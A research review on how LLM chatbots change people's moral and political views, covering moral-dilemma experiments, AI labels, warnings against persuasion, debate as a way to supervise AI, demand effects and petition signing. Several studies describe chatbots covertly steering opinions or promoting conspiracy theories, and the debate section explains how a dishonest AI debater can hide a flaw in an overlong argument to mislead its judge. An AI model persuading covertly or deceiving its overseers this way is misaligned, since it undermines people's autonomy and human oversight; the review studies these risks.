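Lindauer, Singer and several other researchers compared arguments with emotional appeals more directly in a preregistered experiment. An argument for helping distant strangers raised donations about as much as a photograph of a single child in need, and combining them did not work significantly better than either alone. So arguments can increase giving without an emotional photograph, at least when the amounts are small. The AI that beat professional fundraisers was likewise instructed to present facts about what a donation achieves.

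### Judgments that outlast their reasons

In 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy, interviewed students about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional harm, the interviewer pointed out that the story had ruled these out. Many ran out of reasons but kept their judgment, sometimes saying they just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding. Haidt went on to argue that moral arguments often fail because moral judgments come mostly from quick intuitions, with reasoning added later to defend them.

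Critics doubt that the students had run out of reasons. In 2015, Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman reported that many people did not believe the siblings would escape harm. These people still had a reason, but the interviewer refused to accept it. Others think incest is wrong in itself, and it is unclear why that shouldn't count as a reason. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much they increase overall wellbeing, might also struggle to explain why suffering is bad. After allowing for both groups, Royzman and his colleagues found almost nobody who was truly dumbfounded. Other researchers have since reproduced the dumbfounded responses, so the disagreement is mainly about how to interpret them.

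The students could also have defended themselves with the Moorean reply, by rejecting the story's assumption that nobody would be harmed.

The interviewers mostly rebutted the students' reasons and did not offer a strong case for the opposite view. In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene used the same story but gave people either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, a concern that contraception makes irrelevant. When people had two minutes to think before answering, the strong argument moved them more than the weak one did. This is one fairly small result, but it suggests that an argument can shift even a judgment rooted in disgust.

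### Chatbots that follow a moral theory

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o to test whether a chatbot could change people's moral outlooks more broadly. One reasoned as a utilitarian and the other as a deontologist, treating moral rules, such as the rule against harming people, as binding even when breaking them would do more good.

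In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone once more.

The researchers scored the answers with a method called process dissociation, which Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced in 2013. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so a utilitarian accepts it and a strict rule-follower rejects it. In the other ten, the harm achieves too little to be worthwhile, so both reject it. The method assumes that utilitarian thinking decides a person's answer with probability U. When it doesn't, a rule against harm decides with probability D. When neither does, the person accepts the harm. If C is the share of harmful acts that someone rejects in the first ten dilemmas (where the theories conflict) and A is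 the share they reject in the other ten (where the theories agree), then

A = U + (1 − U) × D

C = (1 − U) × D

and therefore

U = A − C

D = C ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose someone rejects nine of the ten acts on which the theories agree and six of the ten on which they conflict. Their U is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and their D is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. If a chatbot persuades them to accept three more acts in the conflict dilemmas, U doubles to 0.6, while D falls only to 0.75. Changing three of 20 verdicts can therefore look like a large change in moral outlook.

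The table gives the average scores from the first study, on a scale where one unit is roughly one SD.

| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Straight afterwards | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Rule-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

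Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it had argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Straight after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 SD in rule-based inclination and 0.98 SD in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73 SD, so more than half of each remained. In the political experiments, about a third of the effect remained after about a month, but people in this study had far more contact with the AI, around 50 exchanges each.

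Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the chatbots' arguments, but all three rounds used the same 20 dilemmas. A participant who remembered that the chatbot had approved of sacrificing one patient could repeat that verdict two weeks later without having become more utilitarian about anything else. The political experiments also asked about the issue the chatbot had discussed, but the researchers claimed only to have changed opinions on that issue. Researchers would need to give people new dilemmas at the follow-up to support a claim about moral outlook.

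The second study added a control group that judged the dilemmas alone, and asked all 274 participants about 11 policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and the death penalty. The researchers report that the rule-based chatbot reduced support for nearly all of them by strengthening rule-based inclinations, with effects of about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any policy.

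These are indirect effects, calculated by multiplying the chatbot's effect on inclinations by the association between inclinations and policy views. The study randomly assigned participants to chatbots, but it did not randomly assign the strength of their rule-based inclinations, so that association is only a correlation. An indirect effect can also appear when average support for a policy has barely changed. The same inclination apparently reduced support for both legal abortion and the death penalty, which is odd if people had adopted a moral theory. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people became warier of approving anything new that might violate a moral value.

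### Pushing ratings towards the middle

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used more ordinary situations, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated eight such scenes from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After four of them, they spent five minutes with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their rating, and after the other four they chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs. They then rated each scene again.

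The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Ratings that started above 5 fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8 two weeks later. Only 26 of the people who returned for the follow-up had given any low ratings, and those ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings in the neutral condition stayed at about 5.4 or 5.5. Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's influence persisted and even strengthened.

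However, the chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where their ratings would tend to move anyway because of regression to the mean. Ratings vary from day to day, and someone who gives a scene 8 is more likely to be having a harsh day than a mild one, so their next rating will tend to be lower whatever happens in between. This effect didn't show up in the neutral condition because the researchers averaged high and low ratings together, so drops in the high ratings cancelled rises in the low ones.

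Teng and colleagues address this by splitting the neutral ratings into those above 5 and those below 5. Straight after the conversation, the ratings the chatbot had targeted had changed significantly, but neither group of neutral ratings had. This is a good reply for the immediate effect, although the result for leniency was close to the threshold for significance (p = 0.045).

Their reply is weaker for the lasting effect. Between the second rating and the follow-up, high ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly, while those that the chatbot had already lowered held steady. The researchers take this as evidence that persuasion lasted. But suppose the persuaded ratings go from 7.5 to 7.0 and stay there, while the neutral ones go from 7.5 to 7.4 and then to 7.1. These ratings would fit the pattern they describe, yet after two weeks the chatbot would have made a difference of only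 0.1 points. Measuring the lasting effect requires comparing the total change from first rating to follow-up between the two conditions, separately for high and low ratings. The paper does not report this comparison.

The chatbot also had little consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved. The claim that participants didn't notice the persuasion is inferred from the fact that they found both chatbots equally likable and convincing, which is not the same as asking them whether they noticed.

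### Reversing a verdict after one counterargument

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tested people's judgments on two well-known moral dilemmas. In both, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone either diverts it towards one person (the switch version) or pushes a man off a footbridge into its path (the footbridge version). In Japan, 56 adults aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83 judged both versions, then read aloud a counterargument that ChatGPT had written against whichever verdict they had given.

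Afterwards, 32% reversed their verdict on the switch case and 37% on the footbridge case. The researchers had predicted fewer reversals on the footbridge case, because pushing a man to his death provokes a strong emotional reaction that arguments supposedly can't change. They found no significant difference. This is some evidence against the idea that emotional judgments are especially resistant to argument, though an experiment of this size could have missed a moderate difference.

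The study had no control group, so some people might have reversed their verdict just from being asked twice. A move from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" also counted as a reversal. People who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse it, as one would expect if many of them had been undecided. Older adults reversed more often than younger adults, but that difference could be due to chance. The two groups also differed in experience, since only 12% of the older adults had used an LLM before, compared with 84% of the younger adults. Trust in AI did not predict who would reverse.

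In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl randomly assigned people to read ChatGPT advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. People's judgments tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and most said they would have made the same judgment without it.

People may defer in this way without finding the argument compelling. According to Tamura and colleagues' summary, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) propose that people check an AI's moral reasoning for obvious mistakes and, if they find none, accept it as "good enough". On this account, failing to find a rebuttal is enough to persuade people. That may be sensible for a trolley puzzle, where little is at stake, but risky for deciding whether to withdraw a relative's medical treatment.

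### Moral issues outside the laboratory

*Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in November 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 2,877 Americans either to discuss transgender rights with GPT-4o for about six exchanges or to have no conversation. They told the chatbot to appeal to each person's moral values, as measured by a questionnaire, but it talked mostly about fairness, whatever the person valued.

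The table gives the estimated effects after adjusting for differences between the groups and for people who dropped out.

| Outcome | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards transgender people (0 to 100) | 3.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Support for transgender rights | 0.09 SD | 0.09 SD |
| Willingness to act, such as by signing a petition | 0.23 SD | 0.04 SD |

None of the effects after a week was clearly different from zero, and Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the gains faded. That fits the estimates for warmth and willingness to act, but the estimated effect on support for rights did not decline. That effect was small to begin with, and with only 1,155 people left at the follow-up, it could no longer be distinguished from chance.

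Even the immediate effects are uncertain, because 12.2% of the chatbot group dropped out before answering, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Those who left may have been the most hostile to transgender rights. Under the worst assumptions about who left, only the effect on willingness to act stays above zero. By contrast, an earlier field experiment found that doorstep conversations with human canvassers reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

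Evidence on other issues is thinner. Karakaş and Jaeger (2025), in *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption after chatting with a large language model*, found that 101 people were less committed to eating meat after talking to ChatGPT, and less inclined to think it natural or necessary. They still thought it as normal and as nice as before. The study compared the same people before and after the chat, so it can't separate persuasion from attitudes drifting on their own or people answering politely.

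*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a thesis from the University of Waterloo, followed people for longer. A GPT-3.5 chatbot discussed either legal kidney markets or free trade with them, using utilitarian, rule-based, emotional or narrative arguments. Every approach changed attitudes at first, but after seven weeks only the narrative arguments still had an effect. When all the approaches were pooled, some change remained at 18 weeks. People who remembered the conversation vividly had moved further, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference. This resembles Greenwald's finding that learning a message is separate from accepting it.

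The least familiar topic was the moral status of digital minds. In an online experiment with about 400 Americans, GPT-4o argued to one group that harming a chimpanzee is as bad as harming a human, and to another that harming a "digital human" would be just as bad. The second group had to imagine a computer simulation of a whole person, able to suffer as people do. After four rounds of conversation, the average rating for harming digital humans rose from 44 to 57 out of 100, and the rating for harming chimpanzees rose from 84 to 88.

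The average ratings for digital humans and chimpanzees both moved a little under a quarter of the remaining distance to 100. The chimpanzee ratings had only 16 points left to rise, so the larger rise for digital humans is weak evidence that people are more open-minded about them because they have never thought about them. Participants also saw their original answers and an instruction to change them if their views had changed, which may have hinted at what the researchers hoped for. Some of the change was in factual beliefs. People became more confident that digital humans could suffer, and those who believed this also tended to think it worse to harm them.

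### Unfamiliar dilemmas and long-held convictions

These results do not show that moral beliefs in general resist argument more than political ones do. The immediate changes in Teng and colleagues' study were equivalent to about 6 points out of 100 towards leniency and 16 towards strictness, and the ratings of digital humans rose by about 12. These are similar to the changes of around ten points in the political experiments. The effect on warmth towards transgender people was about four points, closer to the two or three points for presidential candidates. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in their scales, control groups and conversation lengths. No experiment reviewed here had the same chatbot argue about moral and political questions that were equally familiar to the participants.

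Many issues, like basic income, are both moral and political, so the psychologist Linda Skitka asks people how far their position on an issue reflects their core moral convictions. In a 2012 experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that people whose opposition to torture was a strong moral conviction were less likely to give in when the rest of a group supported it. Resisting an argument may work differently from resisting this kind of social pressure. Andrew Luttrell, Aviva Philipp-Muller and Richard Petty found in 2019 that people who held an attitude on moral grounds were more open to moral arguments against it than to practical ones.

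A verdict on a trolley problem is usually a first reaction. The person has never acted on it or defended it to a friend, and nobody will think less of them for changing it, so they lose about as little by reversing it as by changing their mind about a housing proposal. People with a long-held conviction may have chosen what to eat, whom to marry or which church to attend because of it, and they have probably heard the main arguments against it. The transgender rights experiment comes closest to testing such convictions, though some participants told the chatbot that they didn't care either way. It found small effects that mostly could not be confirmed a week later.

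People's reactions to unfamiliar moral cases seem about as easy to change as their opinions on unfamiliar policies. Their convictions are probably firmer, but the evidence for this comes more from research on presidential candidates and heated public issues than from any direct test. To test it directly, researchers would need to recruit people who say their view on an issue such as abortion is central to who they are, then measure that view months after a conversation in which they could not rebut the opposing arguments.

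## What happens when people argue back or hear the other side

People talking to a persuasive chatbot can object to anything it says, but most say little. In Chen and colleagues' first study, the chatbot typically wrote about nine times as much as the participant. If objections protect people, as the older experiments on distraction and inoculation suggest, a chatbot should be less persuasive when people argue more, or when someone else argues on their behalf.

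Arguing back seems to make people more resistant to true claims as well as false ones. Hearing the other side helps people more, at least when a question has a right answer and someone can find the flaw in the wrong one.

### Whether people argue with a machine

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino ran with S. Jung, in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant. In both cases, an LLM wrote the replies and always argued against the participant's initial position.

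People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used "but" and "however" less often and gave fewer reasons for their own view. They also moved further towards the other side. Tomaino thinks people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying to change a machine's. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many described its position as hard-coded. Arguing makes people come up with reasons for what they already believe, so those who don't argue are easier to persuade.

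To test this explanation, the researchers told some participants that the AI could be persuaded. These people argued with it more, and its advantage over the supposed human shrank. The same thing happened when participants aimed to persuade their partner. The AI also lost its advantage when people received a message they could not answer.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between objecting and not changing one's mind, because the researchers changed how much people argued. However, the AI's advantage is a difference between two groups, so it can shrink if the AI becomes less persuasive or if the supposed human becomes more persuasive. The second explanation seems more likely for the one-way message, because people who would have argued with a human no longer could.

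Other researchers have also kept the messages the same and changed only the label, with mixed results. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot and colleagues expected the AI label to make the messages more persuasive, but it made them less so. People debated a conspiracy theory about Covid-19 with a chatbot labelled as either an AI or a human, such as a trainee social worker. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points with the AI label and 13.8 with the human one. People did not clearly argue back more under either label, but they considered the AI less neutral. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If those people were generally harder to persuade, the result overstates the human label's advantage.

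Boissin and colleagues found that calling a debunking chatbot an "expert" made no difference. They also found that participants who thought they were talking to an AI used a narrower vocabulary, but not significantly fewer words that connect arguments.

In research described by Stanford University (2025), people read messages that argued against their existing views on issues such as vaccination. They were more receptive to the same message, and less hostile to the other side, when they thought an AI had written it. This seems to conflict with Tomaino's findings on one-way messages, though people can be more open to an argument without changing their minds. In the health experiments by Ji and Zhang summarised in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, an "AI-written" label made corrections less persuasive, but strong arguments made up for some of the loss.

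| Study | Topic | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Tomaino | Matters of opinion | More persuasive in conversation |
| Stanford University | Policy issues | People more receptive |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and pseudoscience | No detectable difference |
| *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* | Covid-19 conspiracy theories | Less persuasive |
| *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* | Health corrections | Less persuasive |

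Perhaps people are willing to consider AI arguments about exercise but become suspicious when their health is at stake. Whatever the reason, a label that sometimes makes AI more persuasive is a poor safeguard. In the Covid-19 experiment, the label also made people less likely to accept a correction. Only Ji and Zhang's result gives some reason to think a label might lead people to pay more attention to the quality of an argument.

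### How committed believers resisted

Some participants in the 2024 debunking experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand did not change their minds. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their analysis of the transcripts to describe how these people resisted. Resistance mattered most among those most invested in their conspiracy theory.

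Some of the unconvinced people treated the chatbot as a gullible person. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one wrote. Another was reluctant to accept official government sources as proof that the government was being open. Others argued that liberals had programmed all chatbots, or got angry and told the chatbot to go away. Some just said they hadn't changed their minds.

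Most of these replies question the source without addressing the evidence. That can be reasonable, since people who think officials are lying get little reason to trust them from a chatbot that relies on official reports. But the same reply could be used to dismiss any official evidence, so it doesn't help show whether the theory is true.

The transcripts also can't show that objecting protected these people, because someone who has already decided not to change their mind will write more objections. Robert Love's study of written reactions had the same problem. Wardle and colleagues worry that the conversation may have strengthened some participants' beliefs. This is possible, but an angry reply is weak evidence of it.

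*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports something closer to a backfire effect. When a chatbot's position on spending clashed with people's political values, some chose a more extreme version of their original preference. For example, about a third of conservatives resisted a chatbot that argued for a cut favoured by liberals. The researchers identified this pattern by reading the conversations. People sometimes move further from a chatbot's position for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) found that biased chatbots generally moved people in the direction of the bias, even when it opposed their own party.

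### Warnings about persuasion

Telling people beforehand that an AI may try to persuade them seems to help them resist. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a four-sentence warning that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. A chatbot then argued against each participant's view on housing or one of 15 other political questions. If the participant started near the middle, the chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side.

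The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 60%. The absolute reduction was about 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. People without a warning moved 8.4 points on average, but the interval for that average is 0.5 to 16.3, so dividing 2.1 by 8.4 doesn't give a reliable percentage.

The experiments had no neutral conversation for comparison, so some of the change may have been drift, meaning change that the arguments did not cause. If so, the warning may have reduced persuasion by more than 48%. For example, if unwarned people move eight points, warned people move four, and two points of each change are drift, the warning halves the total change but cuts the persuasive effect by two-thirds, from six points to two.

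In the second experiment, the researchers also told some people which side the AI would take. This had no clear effect beyond that of the general warning, perhaps because people could work out the AI's side themselves after a message or two.

Trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning at least partly targeted persuasion. However, people can keep trusting AI in general and still reject both good and bad arguments during a conversation. The experiments did not compare accurate arguments with misleading ones, and the researchers leave the effect on beneficial persuasion to future work.

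*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a longer lesson, in which people spent about 15 minutes playing the part of an LLM in training. The lesson reduced their odds of being persuaded and raised their ratings of their own AI literacy. But neither those ratings nor trust in AI predicted who was persuaded, so it is unclear how the lesson worked. It may have taught people something the questionnaire did not measure, or only made them warier.

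### Warnings about political bias

A warning can also make people reject true claims. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most economists consider mistaken, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. ChatGPT, which was instructed not to make up evidence, tried to persuade them of the economists' view over three rounds.

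Before the conversation, one group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A second group also read about political donations or statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. A third group read only that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced.

| Warning | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0 to 4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
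|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus information about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The strongest warning also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general notice about bias had no detectable effect.

Democrats read a warning that ChatGPT leaned right, and Republicans read one that it leaned left. The warnings worked about equally well on both groups, even though both talked to the same model with the same instructions. This suggests that people were reacting to the warning rather than getting better at spotting bias in what the chatbot said.

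People who received the strongest warning wrote and argued more, according to another LLM that compared the transcripts. They did not become noticeably more dismissive. This fits Tomaino's finding that people who argue more are harder to persuade, but here the extra arguing protected mistaken beliefs. The arguing could also be a side effect of distrust and have little influence of its own. The warning slightly reduced trust in AI and made people less willing to have an AI challenge their views again.

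Differences in wording may explain why a general notice had no effect here when Orchinik and Rand's general warning roughly halved persuasion. A notice that AI can be biased despite its makers' best efforts describes an honest mistake, while a warning that people can prompt it to manipulate gives readers a reason to suspect deliberate manipulation. The topics also differed, and people may find it easier to hold on to a political attitude than to a factual belief.

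Noticing bias without a warning doesn't seem to help much. In the *Biased LLMs* experiments, about half of the people who talked to a biased chatbot recognised the bias when researchers asked afterwards, but PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* reports that the chatbot influenced them as much as those who didn't. They may have noticed too late, or they may have been the people who paid the most attention to what the chatbot said.

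Whether general scepticism makes people's beliefs more accurate depends on how often chatbots mislead them. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the standard GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.9 points when promoting them and lowered it by 12.9 points when debunking them. Suppose a warning halved both effects and all the theories were false. The warning would make beliefs more accurate on average only if more than 52% of conversations (12.9 ÷ (12.9 + 11.9)) were with a chatbot promoting the theory, and below that share it would make them less accurate.

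A better warning would reduce the effect of misleading arguments more than the effect of sound ones. To test whether a warning does this, researchers would need to randomly assign both who sees the warning and whether the chatbot argues for a true or a false claim.

### One adviser or two

Another way to protect people is to give them a second adviser who argues for the other side. AI safety researchers have studied this arrangement, called debate, as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a debate, a judge hears two advisers defend different answers to a question. In the usual comparison, the judge hears only one adviser, who defends the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

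In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had human advisers argue over questions about a long text. The judge could not read the text, but the advisers could quote from it. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser. Debate worked better with more skilled advisers, but a more skilled adviser arguing alone was more misleading.

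In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used similar questions, with LLMs as the advisers. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. With LLM judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive helped judges answer correctly.

When two equally skilled arguers take opposite sides, the difference between their cases is evidence about which side is right, because the one defending the truth usually has better material. A listener who hears only one persuader can't tell how good the opposing case would have been.

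The comparison puts single advisers at a disadvantage, since few people would keep consulting one who was wrong half the time. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people would have averaged about 69% if Claude had argued for the right answer half the time, slightly less than they scored alone. Claude would have raised their scores if it had done so more than about 55% of the time.

Later studies suggest that judges generally do better with debate than with one adviser, but not always better than with no help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, using LLMs as judges. On every task, the judges did better with debate than with a single adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but otherwise the results were mixed.

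Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on more contentious material in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. People judged claims about Covid-19 after hearing from either one AI or two opposed ones. Debate improved their accuracy by about 10 percentage points more than a single AI did. The advantage was about 15 points for people with mainstream views and 5 for sceptics, who began with mistaken views.

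### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An opponent is most useful when they can point to a mistake. In the reading experiments, a debater could often do this by quoting a sentence that contradicted the other side. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who had been running practice debates between people, described a harder case that they called the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can make an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater knows it must contain an error but can't find it.

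Suppose, for example, that two debaters disagree about whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime. The honest one has run a standard test showing that it isn't, but neither debater can find its factors, and the judge doesn't understand the test. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If only one is false and the judge has time to check only one, the chance of catching the error is one in a million.

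The honest debater could say that a long argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound one. A judge who always believed this complaint would reject every long proof, and one who always ignored it would accept every well-hidden mistake.

The judge could instead let small doubts about each step add up, as in the Moorean reply. But people usually can't tell whether a step is 99.9% or 99.999% likely to be right. If an argument has a thousand independent steps, the chance that they are all right is about 37% if each step is 99.9% likely to be right, and about 99% if each is 99.999% likely.

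Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in 2025. In their version of debate, one AI breaks an argument into steps and the other estimates how likely each step is to be right, without having to find the mistake. They proved that an honest debater can succeed without far more computing power than a dishonest one, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. The thousand-step argument above doesn't meet this condition.

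Political arguments are rarely that long, but ordinary conversation can have a milder version of the problem. The full-speed AI in the 2026 contest made about 37 factual claims per conversation. An opponent with equal time might refute five of them, and the listener would have to guess whether the other 32 were sound or the opponent just didn't have time to refute them.

### Two chatbots and one voter

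In most studies of political chatbots, each participant hears from only one side. Lin and colleagues, for example, had each participant talk to either a pro-Harris or a pro-Trump chatbot, so their results don't show what happens when a voter hears both.

Older experiments with written arguments suggest that much of the effect would cancel out if people heard both sides. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found in 2004 that people who saw competing ways of framing an issue tended to choose the position that fit their existing values. Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2007 that equally strong arguments roughly offset each other, but that a strong argument beat a weak one even when people saw the weak one more often.

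Opposing chatbots may also differ in how persuasive they are. If one campaign used Claude and the other used Grok, and the effects measured in Chen and colleagues' second study offset each other point for point, Claude's side would still gain about seven points. The gap would be even larger if one side's model refused to argue its case.

Hearing from two equally persuasive chatbots on opposite sides might still change a person's opinion. In the earlier example, a voter's rating of 70 is the average of ten things they have heard. If one chatbot adds two facts that point to 10 and the other adds two that point to 90, the new average is (700 + 20 + 180) ÷ 14, or about 64. On this model, hearing both sides makes opinions more moderate, especially among people who had heard little before.

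The closest chatbot evidence comes from Costello and colleagues' first conspiracy experiment, in which a second AI's correction more than reversed the first AI's effect. But the second AI had two advantages, because it spoke last and participants were told that the first AI might have lied.

In a campaign, a voter's conversations with two opposing chatbots might be weeks apart. Chong and Druckman found in 2010 that when time separates competing messages, people often give more weight to the most recent one. A voter who talks to one chatbot in September and the other the day before the election may therefore end up closer to the second chatbot's position, even if both made equally good arguments.

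## Whether the tests capture real changes of mind

Nearly all the effects described so far come from ratings that paid participants gave within minutes of a conversation. Someone might change their rating just to be agreeable, or sincerely change their opinion and never act on it. Politeness probably explains only part of the effects. But ratings predict action poorly, because the conversations that most improve people's opinion of a cause are not the ones that get the most people to act on it.

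### Answers that please the researcher

A demand effect occurs when participants change their answers to please the researcher without changing their minds. Chatbot experiments look vulnerable to this because their purpose is easy to guess. A participant rates a policy, spends ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for it, and then rates the policy again.

Researchers can test for demand effects by telling a random half of the participants what they hope to find. If people answer to please the researchers, the effect should be larger in that half. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) used this test while repeating five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. Knowing the hypothesis made no detectable difference on average. When the researchers also paid people to answer as expected, the results sometimes shifted, but not consistently.

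Those experiments used short materials, such as a news article about a white supremacist rally, so participants had no friendly conversation partner to disappoint. Mummolo and Peterson also argue that participants usually see too little of a survey experiment to guess what the researchers want. Someone who answers the same question before and after an argument can guess this more easily.

A variation on this test can put bounds on the demand effect. Suppose researchers tell some participants that they expect the chatbot to win people over, and others that they expect it to put people off. If the measured effects are 11 and 8 points, the true effect probably lies between them. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson review such methods in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

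Another check is whether effects differ among people known to give flattering answers. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment without AI persuaders, used voting records to identify the 28% of participants who said they had voted in 2024 but had not. The experiment's effects on them were nearly identical to its effects on participants who reported accurately.

Some chatbot experiments also hid the persuasion, so participants had little basis for guessing which answers the researchers wanted. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either covertly favoured it or gave a balanced view. Both groups had the same task, yet their opinions differed by 0.17 SD afterwards and by 0.10 SD three weeks later. In the experiments with politically biased chatbots, people who didn't notice the bias changed their opinions as much as those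 who did.

Lasting effects are further evidence against politeness. Someone who raised a rating to be agreeable has little reason to do so again months later, when they may barely remember the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore think politeness is unlikely to explain the 1.9-point effect that remained five to ten months after their contest between AI and humans. This argument doesn't cover the other 11 points of the immediate effect, which could have been sincere opinions that faded or politeness that ended with the session. About a third or more of the effect remained in the one-month follow-ups, which suggests that more of it was sincere.

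### Signing, giving and voting

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions. The researchers assigned 14,779 British adults to petitions on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI that either tried to get them to sign or discussed a neutral topic. To sign, they had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

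The table shows how much the persuasive conversations added, in percentage points. A dash means the experiment did not measure that outcome.

| Action | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | 12.8 | 19.7 |
| Share of a bonus given to the organisation | 4.9 | – |
| Directing charity money to the organisation instead of an alternative | 11.3 | 6.1 |

The first experiment also let people raise money by clicking a screen up to 100 times. The AI added only 2.3 clicks, and that effect was not statistically significant when one of the eight petitions was excluded. The AI was much better at getting people to sign petitions than to make this extra effort. Signing is a bigger commitment than changing a rating, but it takes only a minute, and the request came straight after the conversation.

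Across the 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment, the researchers found a correlation of 0.05 between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18. Neither figure was distinguishable from zero, but with so few data points the true correlations could be quite different. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second.

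Results for individual strategies are better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other instructions. Yet both raised signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points.

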